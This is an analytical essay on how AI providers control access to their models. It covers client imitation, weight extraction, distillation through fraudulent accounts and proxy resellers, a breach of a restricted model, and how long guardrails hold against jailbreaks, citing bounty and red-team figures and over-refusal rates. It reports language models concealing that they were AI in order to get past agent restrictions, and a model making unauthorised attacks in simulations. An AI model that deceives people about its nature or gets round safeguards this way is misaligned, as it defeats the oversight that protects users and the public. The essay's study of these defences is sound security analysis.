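The contest has mostly died down, although outsiders never ran out of ways to imitate the client. In September 2026, nurguteszeug wrote in *T3 Code* (2026) that workarounds for using a Claude subscription in other harnesses still worked. He avoided them because Anthropic might close his account, a risk he thought silly to take for a few cheaper runs. He instead used T3 Code, which puts a different interface on top of Claude Code.

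Anthropic's legal request got the login removed from the best-known harness, but not from copies of it. The company's technical checks caused interruptions and made its client harder to imitate, but outsiders got past them.

Pricing and a permitted alternative seem to have done more than checking which client was in use. Anthropic mainly cared how much computing each customer used, and the client's identity was a rough indicator of that. Its servers can count tokens directly, and imitating Claude Code does not change the count, so if Anthropic charges Pi's users by the token, it doesn't need to block Pi.

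Customers still have some incentive to cheat as long as Claude Code comes with a discount. A customer who uses $1,000 worth of tokens a month in an outside harness could save $800 by making the harness pass for Claude Code on a $200 subscription. But if her usage fits within the plan's limits, she can save the same amount without risking her account by running the real Claude Code under an interface she prefers. One blogger's choice doesn't show how most customers responded, and Anthropic has not published how many subscribers still use an imitation.

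This arrangement depends on Anthropic's pricing, which has kept changing. On 7 October the company added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team subscriptions, which gives some customers another authorised way to pay for agents. If Anthropic revived the May plan and ended the discount for "claude -p", developers would again have an incentive to imitate interactive use.

### What hardware keys would add

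A stronger form of client attestation would keep the secret off the disk. Many phones and computers have a security chip that holds a private key, which software can use but cannot read. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When a client connects, the server sends it a random number, and the chip signs that number along with a description of the software on the machine. The server checks the signature and the certificate. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity are services for phone app developers based on this idea.

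With this system, an outsider cannot extract the key from the client, because the client never has it, and cannot reuse an old answer, because the random number changes each time. The biggest gain is that a break does not spread as far. Once somebody had worked out Claude Code's hash, everyone who installed his software could use it. To get past a hardware check, an outsider would need a real device or a key stolen from one, and the company could block that key without affecting other customers. Beeper's last workaround, which also tied each user to a real device, had the same drawback.

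A signature from the chip is useful only if the description of the software is reliable. On a locked phone, the operating system prevents the owner from altering other apps, so it can report fairly reliably which app is running. But a programmer usually has full control of her own computer, so she can change the operating system, inspect a program while it runs, and alter what it does. Microsoft avoided this problem on the Xbox One by designing the whole machine, which Anthropic can't do for its customers' laptops.

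Anthropic would also have to turn away customers whose machines could not supply the proof. Programmers often run coding agents on rented servers, on modified versions of Linux, or in software environments that exist for a few minutes while a test runs. Many of these have no suitable chip that the agent can reach. Faults would lock out some honest customers, as the mistaken bans did in January. Anthropic would also depend on chip makers to keep their keys secure.

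None of this would stop an outside program from operating the real Claude Code. The chip would correctly confirm that the genuine client sent the request, but Anthropic would still not know whether a person or another harness was controlling the client. To control such use, Anthropic would have to look at behaviour, such as requests that continue all night, and could then simply charge for it.

### Models that run on phones and laptops

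Some apps run a model on the user's device so that they can work offline or keep the user's data private. Anthropic then has no server to fall back on. Everything the model needs is on the device, including its weights and any filter that checks its answers.

Developers often encrypt the model file. The app may carry the key or fetch it from a server at startup, but it normally has to decrypt the weights in memory before using them. A person who controls the device can then copy the weights from memory, as muslix64 did with the AACS keys.

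In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues measured how common such protection was and how well it worked. They found machine-learning models in 1,468 of 46,753 popular apps from US and Chinese app stores. Of those 1,468 apps, 41% did not protect their models at all. Using fairly simple tools that observe an app as it runs, the researchers extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they tried. If that rate held for every protected app, models could have been extracted from about 80% of all the apps that contained them.

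Those figures are out of date. Most of the extracted models did narrow jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, while phones now also run language models. Language model files are much larger, but the app still has to load them into memory.

A developer could instead run the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that the rest of the device cannot read. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues, in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), report that this can make a model up to 50 times slower. To avoid this slowdown, other researchers had proposed keeping only the most sensitive part of the model in the protected area and running the rest on the faster graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues attacked the existing designs of this kind and found that the exposed part still revealed enough information to help someone steal the model.

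Filters on a device have the same weakness. Apple encrypts files of safety rules that its Apple Intelligence features use to reject or replace certain words and phrases. A developer known as BlueFalconHD recovered the key from Apple's software as it ran and published decrypted copies in July 2025, less than nine months after Apple released the first of these features. The copies showed outsiders which phrases Apple blocked, and therefore which ones it had missed, though the filters stayed on.

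A program on the user's machine can also try to restrict who or what operates it. For example, the makers of biological design tools, which scientists use to design proteins and other molecules, might want to serve humans but refuse AI agents. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found that such safeguards were ineffective against current agents, largely because several leading language models hid or misrepresented that they were AI systems.

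## Limits on who may use a hosted model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers avoids the risk of someone copying the weights from a phone, but it still has to decide whose requests to answer. It rarely meets the people who send them, so it has to infer what it can about them from an account, a payment, a network address and a series of requests.

### What each check can tell the provider

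A customer usually opens an account with an email address or phone number. After that, the provider knows that each request comes from somebody who holds the account's credential. It does not know whether that person is the one who signed up, how many people share the account, or whether one organisation has registered many accounts under different names.

Payment details give better evidence of identity, because a bank has usually checked who owns a card. Accounts that share a card probably belong together, and a provider can refuse a card it has linked to a banned account. But the card identifies only the person or company paying, and a reseller can pay for thousands of strangers.

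Providers estimate a customer's country mainly from her IP address, the number that tells the network where to send the reply. The provider sees the address of the last machine the request passed through, so if a programmer in Shanghai uses a proxy, or relay machine, in Singapore, she appears to be in Singapore. Even a correct location doesn't reveal her nationality, which Anthropic had no way to check when the government ordered it to block foreigners from Fable 5. It also doesn't reveal who owns the company she works for, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

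A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given period, but anyone who needs ten times the limit can open ten accounts. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, says this is why per-account limits fail against large campaigns. It adds that proxies on home internet connections defeat location-based blocks.

A provider learns most about its customers when it admits only organisations it has vetted. Even then, it relies on each organisation to control its own employees and contractors.

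Companies could demand more proof from everybody, but they would lose honest customers who don't want the trouble. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described the leading companies' efforts against misuse as a mixed success and said the companies had to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access.

### The distillation campaigns

American AI companies say their Chinese competitors have collected answers from American models for distillation. If they are right, this is the largest public test of these checks.

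On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had linked each campaign to a lab with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | Anthropic's grounds for attribution |
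|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewording | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

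MiniMax was responsible for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how useful they were. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria and could use the scores to train its own model by trial and error. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and a model trained on such text can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

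The fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If an exchange is one request and its answer, a coding agent that calls the model 50 times per task would reach that number in 14 tasks. A limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also have stopped many ordinary programmers.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

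OpenAI had made a similar accusation on 12 February, in a letter to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, and had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A year later it reported "new, obfuscated methods", so its defences had apparently changed how DeepSeek gained access but not prevented it.

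Google has described an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House also issued a memo that mentioned "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

### Transfer stations

A laboratory can buy access from a business that already has thousands of accounts instead of opening them itself. The most detailed government description of this trade is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, released on 8 September. The agencies add Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

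A transfer station holds many accounts with American providers and sells access to them. The buyer sends a request to the station, which forwards it through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. To the provider, the request appears to come from a paying customer in a permitted country. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, making it harder to detect. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

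These resellers charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They may be able to sell so cheaply partly because tokens cost less through a subscription than through the API. If a $200 subscription yields tokens worth $1,000 at API prices, a reseller could sell them for $400 and still make $200. The agencies say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. SecureWorld reports that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work evenly across them.

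The larger operations also use software that removes identifying details from requests, switches traffic to another route when a provider blocks one, and tests the answers for signs that the provider has tampered with them.

Apple could shut out Beeper by changing what its servers accepted, because Beeper's app was imitating an Apple device. A model provider cannot block a transfer station this way, because the station sends ordinary requests through the interface that every paying customer uses. Only the account holder's stated identity is false. The provider can close the account within minutes of discovering this, but that removes only one account out of 20,000.

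A laboratory can also do without accounts by buying logs of other people's conversations with a model. A software company with a legitimate account may have saved millions of exchanges, and a transfer station can keep a copy of everything it relays. The buyer never contacts the provider, so no check on account, payment, country or rate applies. The buyer can't choose the questions, and couldn't switch to a new model within a day as MiniMax did. But real programmers' sessions with a coding agent are close to what a laboratory would want for training one. A provider can forbid its customers to sell their logs, but would have trouble detecting the sales. The extent of this trade is unknown.

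### Telling a distiller from a good customer

A provider cannot identify a distillation campaign from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt could be ordinary use, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are hard to explain as anything but distillation.

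Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists further signs of distillation from the advisory, including use around the clock without the pauses a person would take, new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost at once, accounts that behave in sync, and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Because distillers divide their traffic among providers and cloud platforms, the agencies also want companies to share what they see. This asks a lot of competitors, and SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

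Honest customers can show many of these signs too. Someone who buys a $200 plan and starts OpenClaw that evening will use Claude all night and may hit her limit on the first day. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone does not prove wrongdoing.

Even an accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. The provider could reduce these errors by acting only on groups of linked accounts, but distillers would then have more reason to make their accounts look unrelated.

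Countermeasures affect honest customers in different ways. The agencies advise stronger identity verification, which takes every customer some time and reduces their privacy. They also advise making the answers less useful for training, for instance by showing less of the model's reasoning or varying its style. A provider can add controlled random noise to its answers, a technique called differential privacy, but stronger protection makes the model less accurate for all users.

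The most contentious advice is to send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller who was told would switch accounts. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would pay full price for worse answers and wouldn't know to complain. When Anthropic wrongly banned users of outside harnesses in January, the users at least noticed, and the company reversed the bans. The agencies say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but providers can do this only if they know who those people are. An evaluator who tests a model without identifying herself could publish results for the wrong one.

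Secrecy about countermeasures may also work least well against distillers, the people it is meant to deceive. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers have sophisticated ways of testing answers for countermeasures. Most honest customers have no such methods.

### China's reply, and what outsiders can check

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day, saying it had no basis in fact or law. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide and said American companies had themselves reported distilling Chinese models extensively. The spokesperson also accused some American companies of abusing a dominant position by writing overly broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements. The Chinese embassy had already called the White House's claims in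 April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The charge of double standards has some force against people who object to distillation itself. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies are fighting lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally. The charge has less force against objections about access. The ministry says China's open-source models are available to companies around the world, so an American laboratory can distil one without using a false customer identity. The ministry defended distillation and complained about the restrictions, but said little about the false accounts and the transfer stations.

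Outsiders still have to take the attributions largely on trust. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* says the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did name models, skills and methods in unusual detail, but an outsider can't confirm that an account belonged to DeepSeek without seeing the records that link them. The claim that the Chinese government probably knew is even weaker, because, as SecureWorld notes, the agencies infer this and present no direct evidence of state direction.

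Some details are also wrong as written. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its models, but they cannot have contributed to the R1 released early that year. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without an account.

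Anthropic's figures cover only the campaigns it found, so nobody can work out what share escaped notice. The company gave no total period for those campaigns, so nobody can work out a daily rate either. It also did not say how many honest accounts its defences caught by mistake. Above all, a count of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. They say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but SecureWorld found no independent estimate of that cost in the advisory.

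Anthropic uses its figures to argue for export controls on chips, which gives it some reason to report large ones. But in reporting them, it also admits that thousands of accounts passed its checks. Since OpenAI and Google have reported similar conduct, somebody probably did extract answers on a very large scale. The evidence that Chinese models depend on those answers is much weaker.

### Claude Mythos Preview

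A provider can avoid most of these problems by giving access only to a few organisations it chooses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave more than 40 technology companies and other institutions exclusive access for defensive work, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the same day. According to The Next Web, they belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group used that member's access, together with information that hackers had earlier taken from the training start-up Mercor, to guess where Anthropic had put the model. When Bloomberg published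 the story on 21 April, the group had reportedly been using Mythos regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that its members could use the model in late April, but the only evidence for when their access began is their own account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond that environment.

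If the group's date is right, the access controls were first broken in under a day, without a jailbreak. The list did keep some people out. Tech Brew points out that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US agency responsible for defending civilian networks.

A limit on who may use a hosted model gets weaker as more people have access. Suppose 2,000 people at partners and vendors can reach a model, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one does is about 86%. With 100 people, it would be under 10%.

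### What stricter identity checks would have stopped

Anthropic responded to the distillation campaigns by tightening verification for its education, security research and start-up programmes, which fraudsters had exploited most. It could also require an identity document for every account. If a proxy network could then rent willing people's identities for $20 each, 24,000 accounts would cost it $480,000, or 3 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. That might ruin a small reseller, but a laboratory that trains frontier models could afford it.

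An identity-document check would probably hurt a network of accounts mainly by slowing it down. After a mass ban, the network would have to find a thousand new people rather than a thousand new email addresses, and it could not reuse the people who had been banned. The check would help less against a company that pools its employees' accounts, because those employees are real people with valid documents. A Chinese passport does not show where its owner lives or works, and a provider that refused all Chinese passports would turn away many honest customers outside China. The check would not affect the sale of logs, because the customers who sell them would already have passed it.

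OpenAI uses tiers of access for cyber work, so an account's standing determines what the model will do as well as whether its owner may use it. The public version of its Astra model refuses advanced hacking requests, accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher-risk get a model that refuses more, and only a small group of testers gets the full hacking capabilities. Most customers don't have to prove anything, since few of them want help with an attack. A thief who takes over an ordinary account also gets much less than the Discord group got.

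The tiers would have done almost nothing to stop the distillation campaigns. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax wanted reasoning, coding and tool use, the main capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the public. A provider could restrict those capabilities to a higher tier only by withholding them from most of its paying customers.

In the Mythos case, a top tier would have had the same weakness as the partner list, because someone Anthropic trusts can let in someone it doesn't. The contractor would presumably have passed an identity check, since Bloomberg reported that they did work for the vendor. Anthropic might have stopped the group if its servers had checked whether each person was allowed to use that particular model, because correctly guessing the model's location would then not have been enough to gain access.

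## Guardrails on hosted models and how long they hold

A customer in good standing can still ask for something the provider doesn't want its model to supply, such as a working attack on a bank's computers. She controls only the text she sends, not the provider's software or its checks, but she can reword her request as often as the provider allows.

Providers use trained refusals, classifiers and account bans to stop outside developers from misusing hosted models. OpenAI says no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse, so it combines several, as Anthropic does.

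### What each layer checks and what it misses

Developers teach a model when to refuse by rewarding it during training for turning down forbidden requests and answering permitted ones. The model processes the whole conversation before it replies, so it can judge a request in context. But the attacker writes directly to the model that has to refuse her, and developers can train it on only some of the ways to word a request. The model also can't reliably tell who is asking, because a program's owner and a thief may describe the same flaw in the same words.

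Refusals also stop some honest customers. On a set of harmless questions about advanced biology, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. Better training had removed most of the mistaken refusals, though the newer model gave slightly more unsafe answers to the most dangerous biology prompts. With the next model, unsafe answers to the most dangerous prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while mistaken refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Some of the prompts came from red-teaming or were synthetic, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

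A classifier is separate from the model, so an attacker has to find wording that gets the model to answer without setting off the classifier. Anthropic's original system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the answer classifier never received the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this by getting the model to give answers that looked harmless on their own. The researchers built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing.

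Classifiers cover only the subjects their makers choose. Anthropic's tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then sorts the answers by kind of risk and blocks the most dangerous. On most other forbidden subjects, an attacker may face little more than the model's own training to refuse.

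Anthropic has greatly reduced the number of ordinary requests its classifiers block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's first paper on the method, reports that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The latest version flags 0.05% of traffic, about one exchange in 2,000, and some of those may be real attacks. But the mistakes probably affect mostly people who work in biology and chemistry, for whom the rate would be much higher than average.

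The probes mentioned earlier check the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a model writes, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to work out the next word. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already calculated the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. One stray number could trigger the probe, so Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over a run of words during training.

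Probes and text classifiers can each catch attacks that the other misses, so they work better together than alone. OpenAI introduced its own probes with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then either blocks it or lets it continue. A false alarm therefore usually delays an honest customer's answer only briefly. However, OpenAI has to train new probes for every model and uses them only where it considers the risk higher.

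These checks each cover one conversation at a time, so someone could ask twenty permissible questions in twenty conversations and put the answers together herself. OpenAI later monitors accounts for such patterns and may respond by watching the account more closely, asking her to apply for vetted access, or banning her. By then she may already have the answers, and the monitoring works poorly if she has spread her questions over accounts that OpenAI can't link.

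OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because people defending computers often make the same requests as people attacking them. A ban can also hurt bystanders, since an app may serve thousands of people through one account. OpenAI therefore lets the app's developer label each request with the user who made it, so that OpenAI can act against that user alone.

Together, the guardrails hinder honest customers most in computer security. Defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to repair it. In OpenAI's tests of such work, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with its standard guardrails and 92% with the looser ones for vetted defenders. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Before launch, OpenAI said it expected the guardrails to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might interrupt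 long-running work with no obvious connection to security.

### Retries, bans and layers that fail together

Suppose a model's trained refusals miss one attack in 10 and a classifier misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past both. An attacker who tries 1,000 times then has about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that every try fails is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

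If the provider bans her after 10 tries, her chance falls to about 1%, even though neither guardrail has improved. But 100 new accounts would restore her 1,000 tries and 63% chance, and the resellers described above hold thousands of accounts.

The example also shows why providers prefer several moderate layers to one very strict one. The share of attacks that get past every layer is the product of the layers' miss rates, while the share of legitimate requests refused is only about the sum of their refusal rates. If trained refusals stop one legitimate request in 100 and the classifier stops one in 1,000, together they stop about 1.1%.

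This advantage depends on the layers failing independently. In the worst case, every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the trained refusals, so the refusals add no protection. One attack in 100 then succeeds, which gives the attacker nearly a 10% chance of success before her first ban. She needs 10 accounts instead of 100 for a 63% chance.

To make this less likely, OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. Some evidence suggests this helps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports that experts attacking the model's biological guardrails got past its own refusals, but the classifier identified the serious jailbreaks. Separate training can't help, however, if a request never reaches the classifier. Earlier, AISI had found configuration errors in OpenAI's products that let harmful material pass in or out without triggering any moderation,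 according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Unlike the attacker in the example, real attackers can also learn from each failure, so their tries are not independent. Once they find wording that works, it will probably work again, so getting a second harmful answer takes much less effort than getting the first.

An attacker often needs more than one answer from a model. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If her technique worked 90% of the time at each step, she would get through 50 steps without a block only about 0.5% of the time. She could retry the blocked steps, but each block would give the provider another reason to look at her account. This is why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, which she would not have to redesign for every step.

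A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a test of hard science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the second attack cost the model most of its scientific ability. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage.

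### How long AISI's experts needed

Most public figures on how long guardrails last against skilled attackers come from AISI's published reports or from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about his team's work at AISI. The table gives the time AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak.

| System | Forbidden subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system from 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
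| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| A model described by Davies | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

AISI's often-quoted 40-fold increase compares the top two rows, the ten-minute and seven-hour cases mentioned earlier. The experts had to invent a new technique for the later system, but both jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI doesn't name the systems, which may have come from different companies, so the increase does not show that guardrails in general became 40 times stronger in six months. Davies says that among recent models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

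Davies attributes the stronger protection for biology than for other subjects on the same model to where companies have spent their effort. AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since a company can block more requests without turning away legitimate customers. AISI also found that some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. A company can therefore truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while users post harmful answers from the same model on other subjects.

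More capable models are not automatically harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies says the large gains came from deliberate investment in classifiers and training. He also says attackers have improved whenever defenders have, and that the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

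The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its guardrails, but the version it gave AISI for retesting had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify the fix. OpenAI says the version it launched blocked every serious cyber jailbreak confirmed in a separate set of outside tests, but those were all attacks the company already knew about.

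Testers have continued to find universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates them against the best-defended systems. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

AISI's times do not form a clear trend, because the systems, subjects and testing conditions differ. The six-hour result for cyberattacks in 2026 does not mean that guardrails have weakened since the seven-hour result for biology, but these figures are not evidence of another 40-fold improvement either.

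### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has tested successive versions of its classifiers by offering bounties to people who can get past them. Each participant looks for one technique that makes the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI models grade the answers against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. Cunningham and colleagues count a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the eight questions, it produces answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

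| Version | Queries by participants | High-risk vulnerabilities | Average queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | About 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | About 114,000 |

Four of the 13 techniques against the oldest version worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one technique worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The people who found the five techniques against the two-stage version spent 33 hours on average, but none of the five got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

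Anthropic then added probes to create the version it considers ready for everyday use. Participants spent more than 1,700 hours in total attacking that version, and none got all eight answers in comparable detail.

The exchange classifier appears to have halved the rate of discovery, but the numbers are small. At the older version's rate, participants would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The two-stage result points the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty for that test, so the comparison is not exact.

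Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of questions in a subject. By that definition, the five high-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system look like universal jailbreaks, since each worked on at least six of the eight questions. The claim that nobody found one depends on a stricter standard, under which a jailbreak must produce answers to all eight questions in nearly full detail.

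A bounty also shows only what its participants could do. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. They might have done the same to the final version, though Cunningham and colleagues report no such result for it.

### Astra's 91.5%

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margins of error are about three and five percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

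The choice of prompts explains some of the difference. OpenAI instructed AI models to write prompts that would jailbreak its GPT models, so the test contains many attacks that work on earlier versions. The effect is clearest in biology. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, while Astra refused 97.3%. Yet Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most dangerous prompts in OpenAI's separate biology test. Astra is clearly better against the jailbreaks in this test, but attackers will now look for prompts that work on Astra.

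OpenAI tried to allow for this by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. The published score combines both halves, so it does not show how much worse Astra did against the unfamiliar attacker. In another test, attacking models could adapt to Astra's answers, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt within a set limit. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is closer to what a persistent outsider would do.

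The 91.5% figure covers only the model's trained refusals, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off, so attacks on the public product should succeed less often. The other 8.5% is the share of a fixed set of prompts that got through. It is not an attacker's chance of success on each try, because an attacker who knew which prompts worked could send only those.

Tests of the whole system gave mixed results. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's standard, which required the model to give forbidden help and still do the work well. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it has added countermeasures. One measured part of those searches used an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours.

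SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested Astra's guardrails on harmful and harmless biology requests. The guardrails refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

No independent tester appears to have published how long an expert needs to break Astra's full guardrails. AISI's list of its red team's posts, which runs to late November 2026, includes one about Astra, but that post covers unauthorised attacks the model made in simulations.

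### What an hour of expert time means

The time AISI's testers take to get past a guardrail is not directly comparable to the time an outsider would need, because the testers have advantages that outsiders lack. When AISI tested the biological guardrails on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave it the company's internal policies and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored them, which helped them find weaknesses more efficiently. OpenAI had also switched off account bans, so the testers could keep trying however many times they failed.

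An outsider as skilled as AISI's experts would probably have needed longer than they did. By the end of the testing, AISI could find universal jailbreaks only with sophisticated techniques, and it set off many warnings while developing them. OpenAI says a real attacker who did the same would probably have lost their account. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

In other ways, the hours overstate the protection. AISI's team is small, while a popular model has millions of users. Suppose a skilled outsider needs 700 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and success comes at random. If 100 such people work separately, the first will succeed after an average of seven hours. If that person publishes the jailbreak, nobody else has to repeat the search.

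Participants in Anthropic's bounty reported their own hours, and the averages include only people who succeeded. Someone who spent 200 hours and found nothing is left out, so the 27-hour average does not show how long a typical participant should expect to spend.

Davies himself calls time "a pretty rough metric". Companies and testers have not agreed on an alternative, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is taking comments until 21 December on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

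The effect of bans is especially uncertain. OpenAI's prediction that it would have banned a real attacker depends on the warnings accumulating on one account. An attacker who spread the same attempts over 100 accounts might trigger only a few warnings on each. Clymer and colleagues estimate the effect of bans by adding time to the attack for each simulated ban. By this method, if a reseller could supply a new account in five minutes, 100 bans would add a little over eight hours.

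## When a jailbreak counts as a defeat

Headlines about a jailbroken model often leave out what the model did. It may have written working ransomware or found a bug that any competent programmer could find. In both cases the guardrail let through something it was set to block, but only the ransomware is the kind of harm it was built to prevent.

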